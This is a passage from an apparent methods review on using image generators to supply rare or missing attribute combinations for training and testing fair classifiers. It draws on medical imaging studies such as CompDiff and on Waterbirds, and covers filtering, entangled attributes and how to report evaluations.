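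Image generators also learn from data in which some combinations are rare. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how an object's usual look can suppress an unusual attribute. For example, a prompt for a dolphin with thorns yields an ordinary dolphin, even though the model can draw thorns. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested models on 113 rare pairs of concepts and on common counterparts, and the models consistently did worse on the rare pairs. An image that lacks the requested attribute is worse than no image, because it enters the training set with a wrong label.

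Fine-tuning the generator on a group requires examples from that group. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), for instance, samples 100 images from each training group for fine-tuning.

In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested generators on groups that were absent from their training data. They removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race from a collection of chest X-rays, eight at a time, and trained generators on the rest. Their generator, CompDiff, encodes each of the three attributes separately. Two radiologists rated the realism of the images from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. For the missing combinations, the average ratings were 2.36 for a generator that received the attributes in its text prompt, 4.17 for CompDiff and 4.92 for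 real X-rays.

A generator trained with more weight on poorly served groups also produced realistic images without separate encoding, scoring 4.13, but CompDiff's images matched the requested medical findings better (0.47 against 0.01, on a scale from −2 to 2). The benefit for classifiers was small. Those trained only on CompDiff's images ranked a diseased image above a healthy one about 79.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for those trained on the prompt-based generator's images.

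Other medical studies also show modest or mixed benefits. In *From Majority to Minority* (2024), synthetic images of skin lesions improved classifiers even when the training set had no images of the minority group, but by less than when it had some. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 balanced synthetic images to real sets of different sizes. The synthetic images made the classifier worse when there were only 500 real images, but with about 20,000 real images it matched a classifier trained on all 58,499.

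Filtering helps only if the filter detects the right faults. For example, a bird detector doesn't confirm that the bird is a waterbird or that the background is land. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) found that selecting the most typical-looking images was also unreliable for one type of classifier. A person should inspect a sample from each generated group and record how often both attributes are correct.

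Searching for real images first is also worthwhile, since a gap in one dataset may not require a generator. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real images retrieved from a large collection were better training material than synthetic ones, partly because the synthetic images had errors in details such as aircraft engines.

### Attributes that cannot be edited apart

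Background swapping assumes that the class is in one part of the image and the spurious attribute in another. This is only roughly true even for birds, because their posture depends on the setting. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their composites can be implausible. They also found that overly tight masks lowered accuracy sharply, while masks that included some of the old background did little harm.

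The assumption fails altogether for hair colour and gender. A generator can change the hair colour, but it may also change the hairstyle, make-up or face shape, because these were correlated with hair colour in its training data. The classifier may then learn from these unintended changes. One can check for them by training linear probes for the other attributes on real images and comparing the probes' predictions before and after the edit.

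### What the test measures after filling

When synthetic images supply the missing combination, a dropped-group test measures the generator as well as the classifier. A high score may mean that the classifier recombines familiar attributes well, or that the generator was trained on many real examples of the combination. A low score may result from poor synthetic images rather than a weak classifier. Researchers should therefore report the score with and without the synthetic images, and name the models that generated the images.

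A group that appears in the training data can serve as a control for testing synthetic images. In Waterbirds, for example, one could replace the 184 real training images of landbirds on water with 184 synthetic ones, made from images of landbirds on land, and retrain the classifier. The drop in accuracy on real images of landbirds on water shows how much worse the synthetic images are for training. A generator that does well on this group may still fail on another, so the control is more convincing if several groups give the same result.

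Test images should be real wherever possible. Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic X-rays to estimate a classifier's accuracy on individual groups. On the nine rarest groups, for which the real test set had only 6 to 47 images each, the synthetic estimates were closer to the truth, with an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.074 for the real images (on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking). On the nine most common groups, the real images were better, with an error of 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the synthetic ones. Even the rarest groups had some real images, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues still consider real images necessary for the final check. For a missing group, testing on real images kept out of both training and tuning, even just a few dozen, is the only direct way to check that the classifier learned the right thing from the synthetic ones.
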